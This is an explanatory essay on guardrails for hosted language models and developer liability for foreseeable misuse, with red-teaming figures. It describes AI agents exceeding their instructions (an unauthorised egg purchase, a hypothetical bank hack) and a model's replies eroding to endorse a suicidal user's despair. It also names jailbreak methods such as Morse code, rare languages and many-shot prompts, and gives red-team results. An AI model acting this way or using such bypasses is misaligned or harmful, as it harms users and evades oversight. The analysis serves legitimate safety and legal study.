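# Mandatory guardrails and developer liability for foreseeable misuse of hosted language models

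## Hosted language models, their guardrails and how they are misused

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and code in response to written requests. It can also carry out tasks on a computer when its developer connects it to other software. Training on very large collections of text produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. The public can use these hosted models only through the developer's website, app or programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

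People sometimes use hosted language models to cause harm, and sometimes the models' use causes harm that nobody intended. Developers respond with guardrails, which are measures that make harmful use less likely or less damaging. Legislatures and courts are still working out which guardrails the law should require and when a developer should be liable for harm that a guardrail could have prevented. Much depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable developer would have predicted that kind of misuse from what it knew or should have found out.

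### Hosting and open-weight release

The main alternative to hosting is open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes models that people can use only through an application, models that outside software can call through an API, models that customers can also retrain through the API for their own purposes, and open-weight models. The first three are hosted.

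A developer that hosts its model handles every request on its own machines, so it can log what users ask, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a developer can require proof of age or profession before it unlocks certain abilities, and can watch for customers who try to remove the guardrails by retraining the model. The developer can also change the model after launch, which lets it quickly correct a newly discovered flaw for every user at once.

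A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these controls. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or trace abuse to its source, and that a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. A person with some technical skill can retrain a downloaded copy to remove its guardrails and then share it. Download sites can delete the file, but copies on private machines remain, so the developer cannot recall a published model, although it can still publish a hosted one later. In return, open weights let outside researchers examine a model closely and let users keep sensitive data on their own premises.

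Hosting gives a developer only partial control over misuse. A customer who retrains a model through the API may weaken its guardrails, and the developer will notice only if it is monitoring. Some developers have promised certain customers not to retain their data, which leaves fewer records to examine afterwards. Someone who stole the weights would have something close to an open-weight model, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

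### The path of one request

A user might ask a hosted model to turn a published software flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a computer. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to find weak points by attacking their systems, have good reason to ask for this, and an intruder would type the same words. Developers arrange their guardrails differently, but the request usually encounters most of the following layers.

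**Access checks** come before the request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a trusted tier for users who want help with advanced security work. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals verify their identity. On a set of test tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% for ordinary users and 92% for users in the trusted tier. An identity check establishes who opened the account but not what that person intends, and it fails if someone else has taken the account over, which OpenAI lists as a threat. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content if it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, though the prediction can be wrong.

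**The filter on the request** is usually a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. OpenAI's first classifier is fast but determines only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It sends any message that does to a slower, more careful check. Anthropic describes four categories for the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Exploit development is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block for Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust, so the filter would block the penetration tester's request as well as the intruder's.

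The text of a request seldom shows which of the two sent it. That depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission, and the filter has no information about either. Anthropic therefore builds in a safety margin, so the filter also stops many requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. This leads to false refusals, in which legitimate requests are blocked. On Fable 5, a triggered filter can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing it. According to early company figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover.

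**Trained refusal** is built into the model itself. During training, people rate the model's answers and developers expose it to known tricks, so that it learns to decline certain requests even when they are disguised. Unlike a quick filter on a single message, the model responds to the whole conversation, so a user's explanation can change its answer. This is useful when the explanation is true, but the model cannot check it with the tester's client. Anthropic found that another model, Mythos 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Users also look for jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Older ones include putting the request into Morse code, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. Developers can also adjust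 what a model refuses for particular users. Astra, for example, refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

**A filter on the answer** can catch harmful content even when the request was worded innocently. At OpenAI, a second model compares the draft answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class. For some uses, the company also measures patterns of activity inside the model as it generates the answer. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the output pauses until a separate check clears or blocks it. These checks cover only text within the conversation, so if a user asks for several fragments, each acceptable on its own, and combines them elsewhere, there may be no single answer to block.

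**Account monitoring** covers a longer period. When an account passes a set threshold, OpenAI may send it for further automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company can then watch the account more closely, restrict what it can do, invite its holder to apply for the trusted tier, or suspend or ban it. Only a record over time can distinguish repeated attempts to build exploits from one curious question. However, review often happens after the model has given its first answers, and a banned user can return under another name. OpenAI's threat model includes people who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products. If they also used another company's model, each developer would have only part of the record.

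The last step is reporting, in which the developer passes its findings to an outside party, such as the police or the business that relayed the request. A report is of little use if the developer cannot identify the user. To help with this, OpenAI lets businesses that serve many people attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one offender without cutting off the whole business.

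Engineers call this stacking of imperfect measures defence in depth. It works best when the layers fail for different reasons. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters so that one weakness is less likely to affect both. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that technical guardrails do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts.

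### Intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and malfunction

In intentional misuse, the user means to cause harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a user who has a model write a computer worm that damages machines around the world. A user might also have a model write hundreds of convincing emails that trick people into giving up their bank passwords.

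Unintentional misuse harms the user or someone else without the user intending it. For example, a woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls asks whether to take a blood thinner, and acts on the answer without seeing a doctor. The right answer depends on weighing her risk of stroke against her risk of internal bleeding, which is hard even for a physician, and she lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake. Or a teenager with an eating disorder asks for a plan to lose weight quickly, and gets one that might be ordinary advice for a healthy adult but could harm the teenager.

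In a malfunction, the model does something wrong while someone is using it in an ordinary way. Ramakrishnan recalls that Operator, an OpenAI agent that carried out tasks on the web, spent $31 of a user's money on eggs without being told to buy them. In a more serious hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts.

Developers often make only one distinction between these cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for instance, separates malicious people who use the model from unauthorised actions by the model itself. That distinction suits cybersecurity, but it has no obvious place for the woman with the blood thinner, who is not malicious and whose model may have worked exactly as its developer designed it to.

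The boundaries are hardest to find in a long conversation about suicide. A user might start by asking for help with schoolwork and, over some weeks, begin to write about loneliness and then about wanting to die. The model urges him to talk to someone and gives him the number of a crisis line. Later he says he is writing a story and asks how tall certain buildings are, and the model tells him. As the conversation continues, the model's replies become warmer and less careful, and it eventually agrees with him that nobody would miss him.

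If he had decided to hurt himself and invented the story to get past the guardrail, this looks like intentional misuse, with himself as the victim. But he may have had no such plan when he began. He may have come for company and grown dependent on a program that was a poor substitute for it, which would make the misuse unintentional. The final replies look like a malfunction in either case, since no developer wants its model to encourage a suicide, and Ramakrishnan notes that the guardrails trained into a model can weaken over the course of an interaction. The answer about the buildings is harder to classify, because it was accurate and would have been harmless if almost anyone else had asked.

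Each of the three descriptions can fit a different part of the same log, and the log may not show what the user intended at each point. A filter that checked each message alone would have passed the schoolwork, the story and the buildings. In tests that OpenAI designed to imitate such situations, the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. The company has therefore added a guardrail that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

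### The parties, and two kinds of legal duty

Up to four parties are involved when a hosted model causes harm. The developer trains and hosts the model. A deployer is a business that builds a product on someone else's hosted model, such as a writing assistant for small firms. The user types the requests. The injured third party is someone outside the exchange, like the pensioner who loses her savings to an email the writing assistant wrote. There is no separate deployer when people use ChatGPT, because they deal directly with the developer. In the conversation about suicide, the user is himself the person harmed, though his family may be the ones who sue. The deployer often knows its customers better than the developer does and can give the model standing instructions for its product, while the developer controls the model's training and can cut off the deployer's access.

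The law can act on these parties before or after harm occurs. A mandate is a requirement set in advance, such as a statute that orders developers to check users' ages. A regulator can penalise a company that ignores a mandate even if nobody has been harmed. Liability is a duty to pay for harm that has already happened, and enforcing it normally requires an injured person willing to sue. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless. Negligence, the more usual basis, requires a failure to take reasonable care. Breaching a mandate can also make a company more likely to be found liable, since courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

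A negligence claim has four elements. The defendant must have owed a duty to take reasonable care towards people in the plaintiff's position, and must have breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind that the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage clearly qualify, but Ramakrishnan notes that American courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

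## What makes a misuse foreseeable

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have predicted, so a company that never considered a danger can be as liable as one that considered it and went ahead. But lawyers use the word at three points in a negligence case, and a misuse can be foreseeable at one and not at another.

### Duty, care and the scope of liability

Much of the American debate concerns the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of tort law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 2010. Courts need not follow it, though some have adopted parts of it. According to Steenson (2023), the Restatement removes foreseeability from the question of duty and makes it a factor in breach.

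Duty comes first, and the judge decides it for a whole class of cases, such as claims against shops for crimes in their car parks. Judges have often ended lawsuits at this stage because they considered the harm unforeseeable. The Restatement's drafters disapprove of this. Their default is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes others reasonable care, and a judge who makes an exception should state the principle or policy behind it. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that the drafters object because the jury normally decides how likely a harm was, and a judge who finds no duty because the harm was unforeseeable takes that decision away from them.

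States differ on whether courts should consider foreseeability when deciding if a defendant owed a duty of care. In 2009 Iowa's supreme court told lower courts to leave it out of that decision. *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015) examines this change. The Supreme Court of California still weighs foreseeability, along with factors such as how certain the injury is and how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct. To avoid a duty in Iowa, a developer would therefore need a policy argument, for example that liability would drive useful models off the market. In California it could also argue that the kind of harm was too hard to predict.

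Once there is a duty, the jury decides whether the defendant took enough care. The main considerations are how likely harm was, how severe it could have been and how burdensome the precautions were. The Restatement applies "foreseeable" to both likelihood and severity. Zipursky takes this to mean that jurors should estimate both as a reasonable person would have before the event. Foreseeability is a matter of degree here. For example, a small chance of a stolen password calls for less care than the same chance of an epidemic.

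Foreseeability also bears on which harms a careless defendant must pay for. The Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In a classic example, a father hands his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot. He is not liable for the foot injury, because his conduct was careless only in risking that the gun would go off, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Zipursky uses the example to show that a pure foreseeability test can give a different answer, since anyone could foresee that a child might drop a gun.

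The same reasoning applies to a hosted model. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out the filter that stops its model from writing exploits, and a hospital loses its records to one of those exploits. That is the kind of harm the filter was meant to prevent. Now suppose a student stays up all night reading exploit code and crashes his car in the morning. Even if the filter would have prevented the crash, this is not the kind of harm it was for.

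Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as crimes, because people predictably commit both. Companies apply it when they assess risks in advance, whereas negligence law considers foreseeability after someone has been hurt.

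The term "intended purpose" is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A program for sorting job applications has an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model can, in the Act's words, competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). If a provider sells a chatbot for almost everything, a use falls outside the intended purpose mainly when the provider has ruled it out, for instance in its terms of use. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also leaves open how specific the prediction must be, because it repeats the words "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining them.

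### How specific the prediction must be

Whether a misuse is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Someone will certainly use a general-purpose model for fraud, but almost certainly no developer will predict that a man in Leeds will pose as a water company and write to 300 pensioners asking them to confirm their bank details. If a court uses the general description, every fraud is foreseeable and the concept excludes nothing, whereas under the particular description no fraud is foreseeable. The court cannot use the facts to choose between the descriptions, because the facts are the same under both.

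California's courts use both levels, at different stages. In the Supreme Court of California's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Company* (2011), a lorry driver had stopped beside a motorway to eat a snack, and another driver veered off the road, hit the trailer and died. Vehicles do leave the road and hit what is standing beside it, even though nobody could have predicted that this man would do so at that spot, and the court refused to exempt the lorry driver's employer from the ordinary duty of care. The California Courts of Appeal (2014) later repeated the test, in which the judge considers whether the "category of negligent conduct" is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm that occurred. The jury then considers the particular facts when it decides on negligence and causation, according to an earlier California decision, *Akins v. Sacramento Municipal Utility District* (1992), excerpted by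 the legal research company Alexi.

Whether a misuse is foreseeable depends partly on how one describes the developer's conduct. If pensioners were defrauded by emails written with a hosted model, their lawyer would say the developer let new accounts produce hundreds of personalised emails without any check, which makes this kind of fraud quite likely. The developer would say it offered a writing tool, and offering a writing tool does not make such fraud likely.

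The Restatement rejects foreseeability by category as a reason either to deny a duty or to create one. Under its approach to the scope of liability, a court first identifies the risks that made the conduct careless and then considers whether the injury is among them. Those risks determine how specifically the injury is described. In the Restatement's view, a foreseeability test alone leaves people uncertain about "what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time".

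The legal scholar Anat Lior would judge foreseeability at a very general level. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reports Lior's argument that alignment failures, in which a model does something people didn't want, are foreseeable as a class even when no single one is. The same reasoning would also cover fraud. Yao accepts that this argument helps establish some duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. Yao would look in the record of the interaction for the point at which the AI system departed from what the user had authorised. That approach suits cases where an agent spends its user's money without permission, but it helps less with the man in Leeds, because he authorised everything.

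In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues for a more empirical approach, with tests of each model for each use the developer anticipates. Rane argues that people are bad at predicting what models do because they expect a fluent machine to think like a person. Intentional misuse is partly an easier case because wrongdoers behave in familiar ways, so the developer can usually guess what they will try. Tests still need to establish how much the model would help them.

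These disagreements lend some support to a sceptical remark in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, part of an online casebook, that judges deciding what is foreseeable have commonly been making policy. Even so, the Restatement's method fits hosted models fairly well, because a claim about a missing guardrail already includes a description of a risk. The most useful description is general enough for a developer to have predicted the misuse and specific enough to point to a precaution. For example, "fraud" is too broad to tell an engineer what to build, but "hundreds of near-identical requests for bank details from a week-old account" suggests limiting volume and checking the account, and a developer could have thought of it before anyone lost money. Courts would still need judgment to choose the right description, since a good lawyer can think of a precaution for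 almost any injury after it has happened.

### Evidence of what a developer knew or should have known

The most direct evidence that a misuse was foreseeable comes from the developer itself. OpenAI, for example, includes the takeover of a trusted user's account in its own list of threats, so it could not easily call such a takeover unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan points to the commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023 to test their models for misuse, including ways a model might make it easier to develop weapons.

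Internal records can reveal more than published ones. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long use of ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. The complaint alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan reports these as the two sides' positions, not as findings. OpenAI's answer is useful to both sides, because testing for harm to mental health is evidence that a company took care and also that it had thought of the danger.

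A developer can see from its logs what users have already done. It might find, for example, that fifty accounts tried the same trick before one succeeded. Complaints from users, deployers or the police provide similar evidence, and their dates can establish when the developer learned of the misuse.

Published incidents and research help to prove what a developer should have known, even if nobody there had read about them. Rane cites a 2023 news report of a man who ended his life after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to do so for the sake of the climate. Even if the allegation was false, a company that launched a companion chatbot afterwards could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Similarly, any developer could test for "many-shot jailbreaking" after researchers described it in 2024. In this technique, a user fills a very long prompt with invented examples of a model complying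 with harmful requests.

For a hosted model, the date for judging foreseeability keeps moving because the developer continues to receive logs after launch. A misuse that nobody could have predicted at first may be foreseeable three months later. A chainsaw manufacturer, by contrast, has to do most of its predicting before the sale.

### Whether a developer must go looking

A developer might have no worrying test results because its model is safe or because it ran no tests. The Restatement's comments partly address this, since reasonable care sometimes includes trying to find out how likely an injury is.

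Rane goes further, arguing that a developer that keeps its model's workings private should have an affirmative duty to investigate the model's behaviour thoroughly, document its attempts to correct harmful tendencies, and explain the results to outsiders. Only the developer has the access and computing power to do this properly. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reaches a related conclusion from fiduciary law. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must look after the interests of someone who depends on their judgment. Lange argues that developers of assistants used over long periods are in that position, because users rely on them and cannot see their evaluations or monitoring. They should therefore monitor for harm across all their users, Lange argues. A developer could breach such a duty even if no user came to harm, but would owe it to users and not to the pensioners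 who receive the emails.

Neither duty has an obvious limit. Rane would have independent testers cover a representative sample of the full range of actual uses, which is feasible for a hiring tool but much harder for a model that people use for nearly everything. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that the foreseeable misuses of a general-purpose model are so many and varied that its developer is far less able to anticipate or insure against them than the developer of a model that only diagnoses diseases. A workable duty would probably have to concentrate on the gravest harms and on those that already appear in logs and complaints.

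Juries may also expect too much foresight. People who know an outcome tend to overrate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Suppose that in one month 10,000 people ask a model what dose of a common medicine is dangerous, and one of them takes an overdose. The developer saw 10,000 similar questions, nearly all from worried parents, nurses, novelists and the merely curious, but the jury sees one conversation in which everything looks like a warning. Rane summarises studies suggesting that people also judge a harm more foreseeable when the victim is vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person, and see someone who broke a norm as more of a cause. Jurors should take the developer's position before the event, but this is hard to do. Dated test results and a count of similar conversations that ended harmlessly would help them.

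Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages developers from testing for dangers at all. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff can use the test record to prove both that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew. A company that never ran the test has no such record. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish outrageous or reckless conduct. Manufacturers of toxic substances have had the same incentive not to test, but regulators can require them to test and report, and Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI.

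Records of use create a similar incentive. Victims of a cyberattack will usually find it easier to show which model the attacker used if a developer hosted it and kept logs than if the attacker downloaded it. Because victims must prove causation, a developer has some reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, the developer would have to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury would find the open release careless.

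A duty to investigate partly answers the objection, because it makes wilful ignorance a breach in itself. But the plaintiff must still prove that the missing tests would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody has run them. Rane proposes letting diligence count in the developer's favour. Courts would presume that a model's behaviour is unpredictable and that people should not use it where it could do significant harm. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing its analyses, submitting to independent tests and letting others check the data. Rane writes that the developers of the main private models publish no analyses of how those models could go wrong. In fact, OpenAI and others do so in their system cards, though they still choose what to include.

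Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider creating the opposite incentive by allowing extra damages against a developer that injures someone and had failed to discover and disclose the harm or to employ independent investigators. He doubts that any such change would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate before harm occurs. His objection is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone to enforce a duty to investigate. If honest testing only produces better evidence for plaintiffs, the most careful companies will hold the most evidence against themselves.

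### Four misuses compared

Ramakrishnan describes several misuses in order to argue against strict liability. They are also useful for testing what foreseeability can establish under negligence.

In one example, a model teaches programming to a beginner, who learns to break into databases and empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The developer could foresee that some pupils would use their skills to steal, as could any university that teaches computing. But nothing in the example distinguishes this pupil's lessons from an honest pupil's, so the only apparent precaution is to teach everyone less well. The Restatement's comments, which Ramakrishnan quotes, discuss a similar case in which courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers hold valid licences, even though some will predictably drive badly. Selling cars is ordinary and useful, so a judge should consider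 whether liability would be good policy before a jury hears the claim. A court might see the tutor differently if the pupil had said whose wallet he was after, because the developer could then have known about that user's plan.

In another, a model makes it much easier to send large numbers of emails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to far more computers than he could have reached before. This misuse was more foreseeable than the pupil's because criminals have sent malware by email for decades, so the developer could have predicted both the method and the harm. Ramakrishnan still finds it implausible that the developer should pay simply because its model enabled the attack. Shops, charities and schools send bulk email too, and the ability to do so quickly is not abnormally dangerous. But because the developer could have predicted the attack, it had reason to look for precautions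 that would not hinder those senders, such as scanning attachments or watching for sudden bursts of mail from new accounts. Whether it should have adopted them depends on their cost and how well they work.

The third user is a lawyer who tells a model, truthfully, that he is researching liability for AI. While they discuss how a model might respond to a depressed person, the model tells him the heights of nearby bridges, and he then uses the information to kill himself. The developer could foresee that some people who ask such questions will be at risk and that some will invent a professional reason. This man's reason was real, so even a perfect check of his profession would have let him through. A developer that acted on the general prediction alone would have to refuse everyone who researches suicide, including people trying to prevent it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the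 developer strictly liable here. But he would not rule out liability if the user had shown strong signs of distress and the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected them. The model might give the same information in both cases, but in the second the developer could have learned that this particular user was at risk.

A model that helps to design a pathogen is unlikely to lead to an epidemic, because very few users would want to cause one and fewer still could, but the harm could be enormous. The developer also cannot claim to be surprised by such misuse, because it has publicly promised to test whether its models help with weapons. Ramakrishnan agrees that the ability to design or synthesise new pathogens without human help is plausibly abnormally dangerous, unlike the ability to send email. However, courts have generally refused to impose strict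 liability on sellers of highly dangerous things, as opposed to users.

Under negligence law, foreseeability would make a strong case for some duty of care but would not determine what the duty requires. A model's help can range from explaining a textbook chapter on viruses to designing a new virus, and the risk rises gradually across that range. A court would need to know how much the model added to what the user could have found elsewhere, and whether the right precaution was a filter, access only for approved laboratories, or no release. Vaccine researchers may need much of the same help, and a developer that refused every request with a foreseeable misuse would have to refuse them too.

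## How far guardrails stop deliberate misuse

A developer's decision to leave out a guardrail matters less if the guardrail would have failed anyway. Most of the evidence on how well guardrails stop deliberate misuse comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with its developer's permission. Some testers report the share of harmful requests the model declines, while others report the number of attempts per successful jailbreak or the hours an expert needs to find one.

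### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The broadest official evidence is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. They found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails.

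Some systems took much longer to break than others. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and a newly invented jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. These times measure only how long it took to make the model comply, not whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

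Biology is among the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that experts needed about 5 hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute's testers also found malicious requests that some models answered without a jailbreak. Biology is better defended partly because a category with few innocent uses is easier to block without hindering legitimate users. Few people need detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus, whereas a fraudulent email looks much like any other email.

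In a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of guardrails mostly to the effort developers put into building and testing them. Weak guardrails on a new model may therefore reflect its developer's priorities more than the limits of the technology.

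Testers could still bypass guardrails in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's red team also obtained hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Automation makes the number of hours experts need to break a model a less reliable measure of its safety, because someone who obtains a finished attack program does not need the skill to write it.

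### Filters for questions about weapons

The most detailed figures from a developer concern Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It checked requests and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that this version added 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They set out to reduce the extra computing and make the filters harder to beat.

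The final system has two stages. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every exchange while the model is writing its answer. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers it needs. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second, slower classifier, and the system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

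Anthropic tested four successive guardrail designs by asking red-teamers to find a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points a full answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as one from an unguarded model. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk jailbreak.

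| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

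The final design needed 3.5% as much computing as the earlier one. If the earlier design added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model, as the first version did, the new one adds less than 1%. To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the filter for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have come from real wrongdoers, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. But most users never ask about pathogens, so the filter would flag a virologist's queries far more often than that average. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged more innocent scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

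The evidence that the final design is harder to beat is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. No method extracted all eight answers at the required level of detail. But one success is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final design were no better than the two-stage design before it, testers would still have found at most one jailbreak about 48% of the time. Had it been no better than the oldest design, the chance of that result would have been about 12%. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

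A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions while applying two jailbreaks that had beaten the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who got past the filter this way would have received worse advice, and might not have known which parts were wrong. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

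### Cyberattacks

OpenAI tested the refusals trained into GPT-6 Astra without the model's added filters. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the improvement also holds over longer sessions. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI needs safeguards beyond trained refusals.

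Anthropic sells the same model with two levels of protection, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which makes it easier to see what the guardrails withhold. The *System Card* (2026) for both versions reports that Mythos 5.1, with its guardrails off, produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials that used known flaws in the Firefox browser, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Fable 5.1 has the same weights but stricter filters, and like Fable 5 it usually passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 helps attackers no more than Opus 4.8, which still gives them some help.

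Three outside firms attacked Fable 5.1's guardrails. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers could help both defenders and attackers. It got useful information for only two questions, both dual-use. These guardrails held up much better than ones that can be jailbroken in ten minutes, but the developer hired the testers and published the results.

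The UK institute had more success with an earlier release, Claude Fable 5. SC Media reports that the institute's testers found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two days they had extended it to malicious tasks with several steps, but they did not complete a long attack from start to finish. The institute cautioned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so these times don't fairly show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

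Guardrails sometimes fail even without a jailbreak. Anthropic tested the model with plainly harmful requests in seven languages and 16 subject areas. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the API with no standing instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own app. With those instructions, it also refused 0.34% of innocent but sensitive requests, up from zero. The grading was strict, and some answers graded as harmful discouraged drug use while giving details meant to make it safer. But a deployer who uses the API without writing safety instructions gets the weaker result, unless the filters catch the request.

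Filters against cyberattacks disrupt legitimate use more than the figures for weapons suggest. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about Anthropic's published results, paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and attributes the difference to cybersecurity filters that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. However, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive cybersecurity work than Fable 5 did at launch.

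A hosted model's guardrails can improve quickly after a failure. One jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious enough to prompt US export controls. When the model returned, its new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure applies only to that known technique, not to other existing or future attacks.

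Developers and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an attacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic says there is no agreed scale for settling such disputes. Its proposed scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic reports no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 on this scale, but because the company both designed and applied the scale, a court might reasonably want an independent assessment.

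### Why a small failure rate is not enough

A guardrail that seldom fails can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

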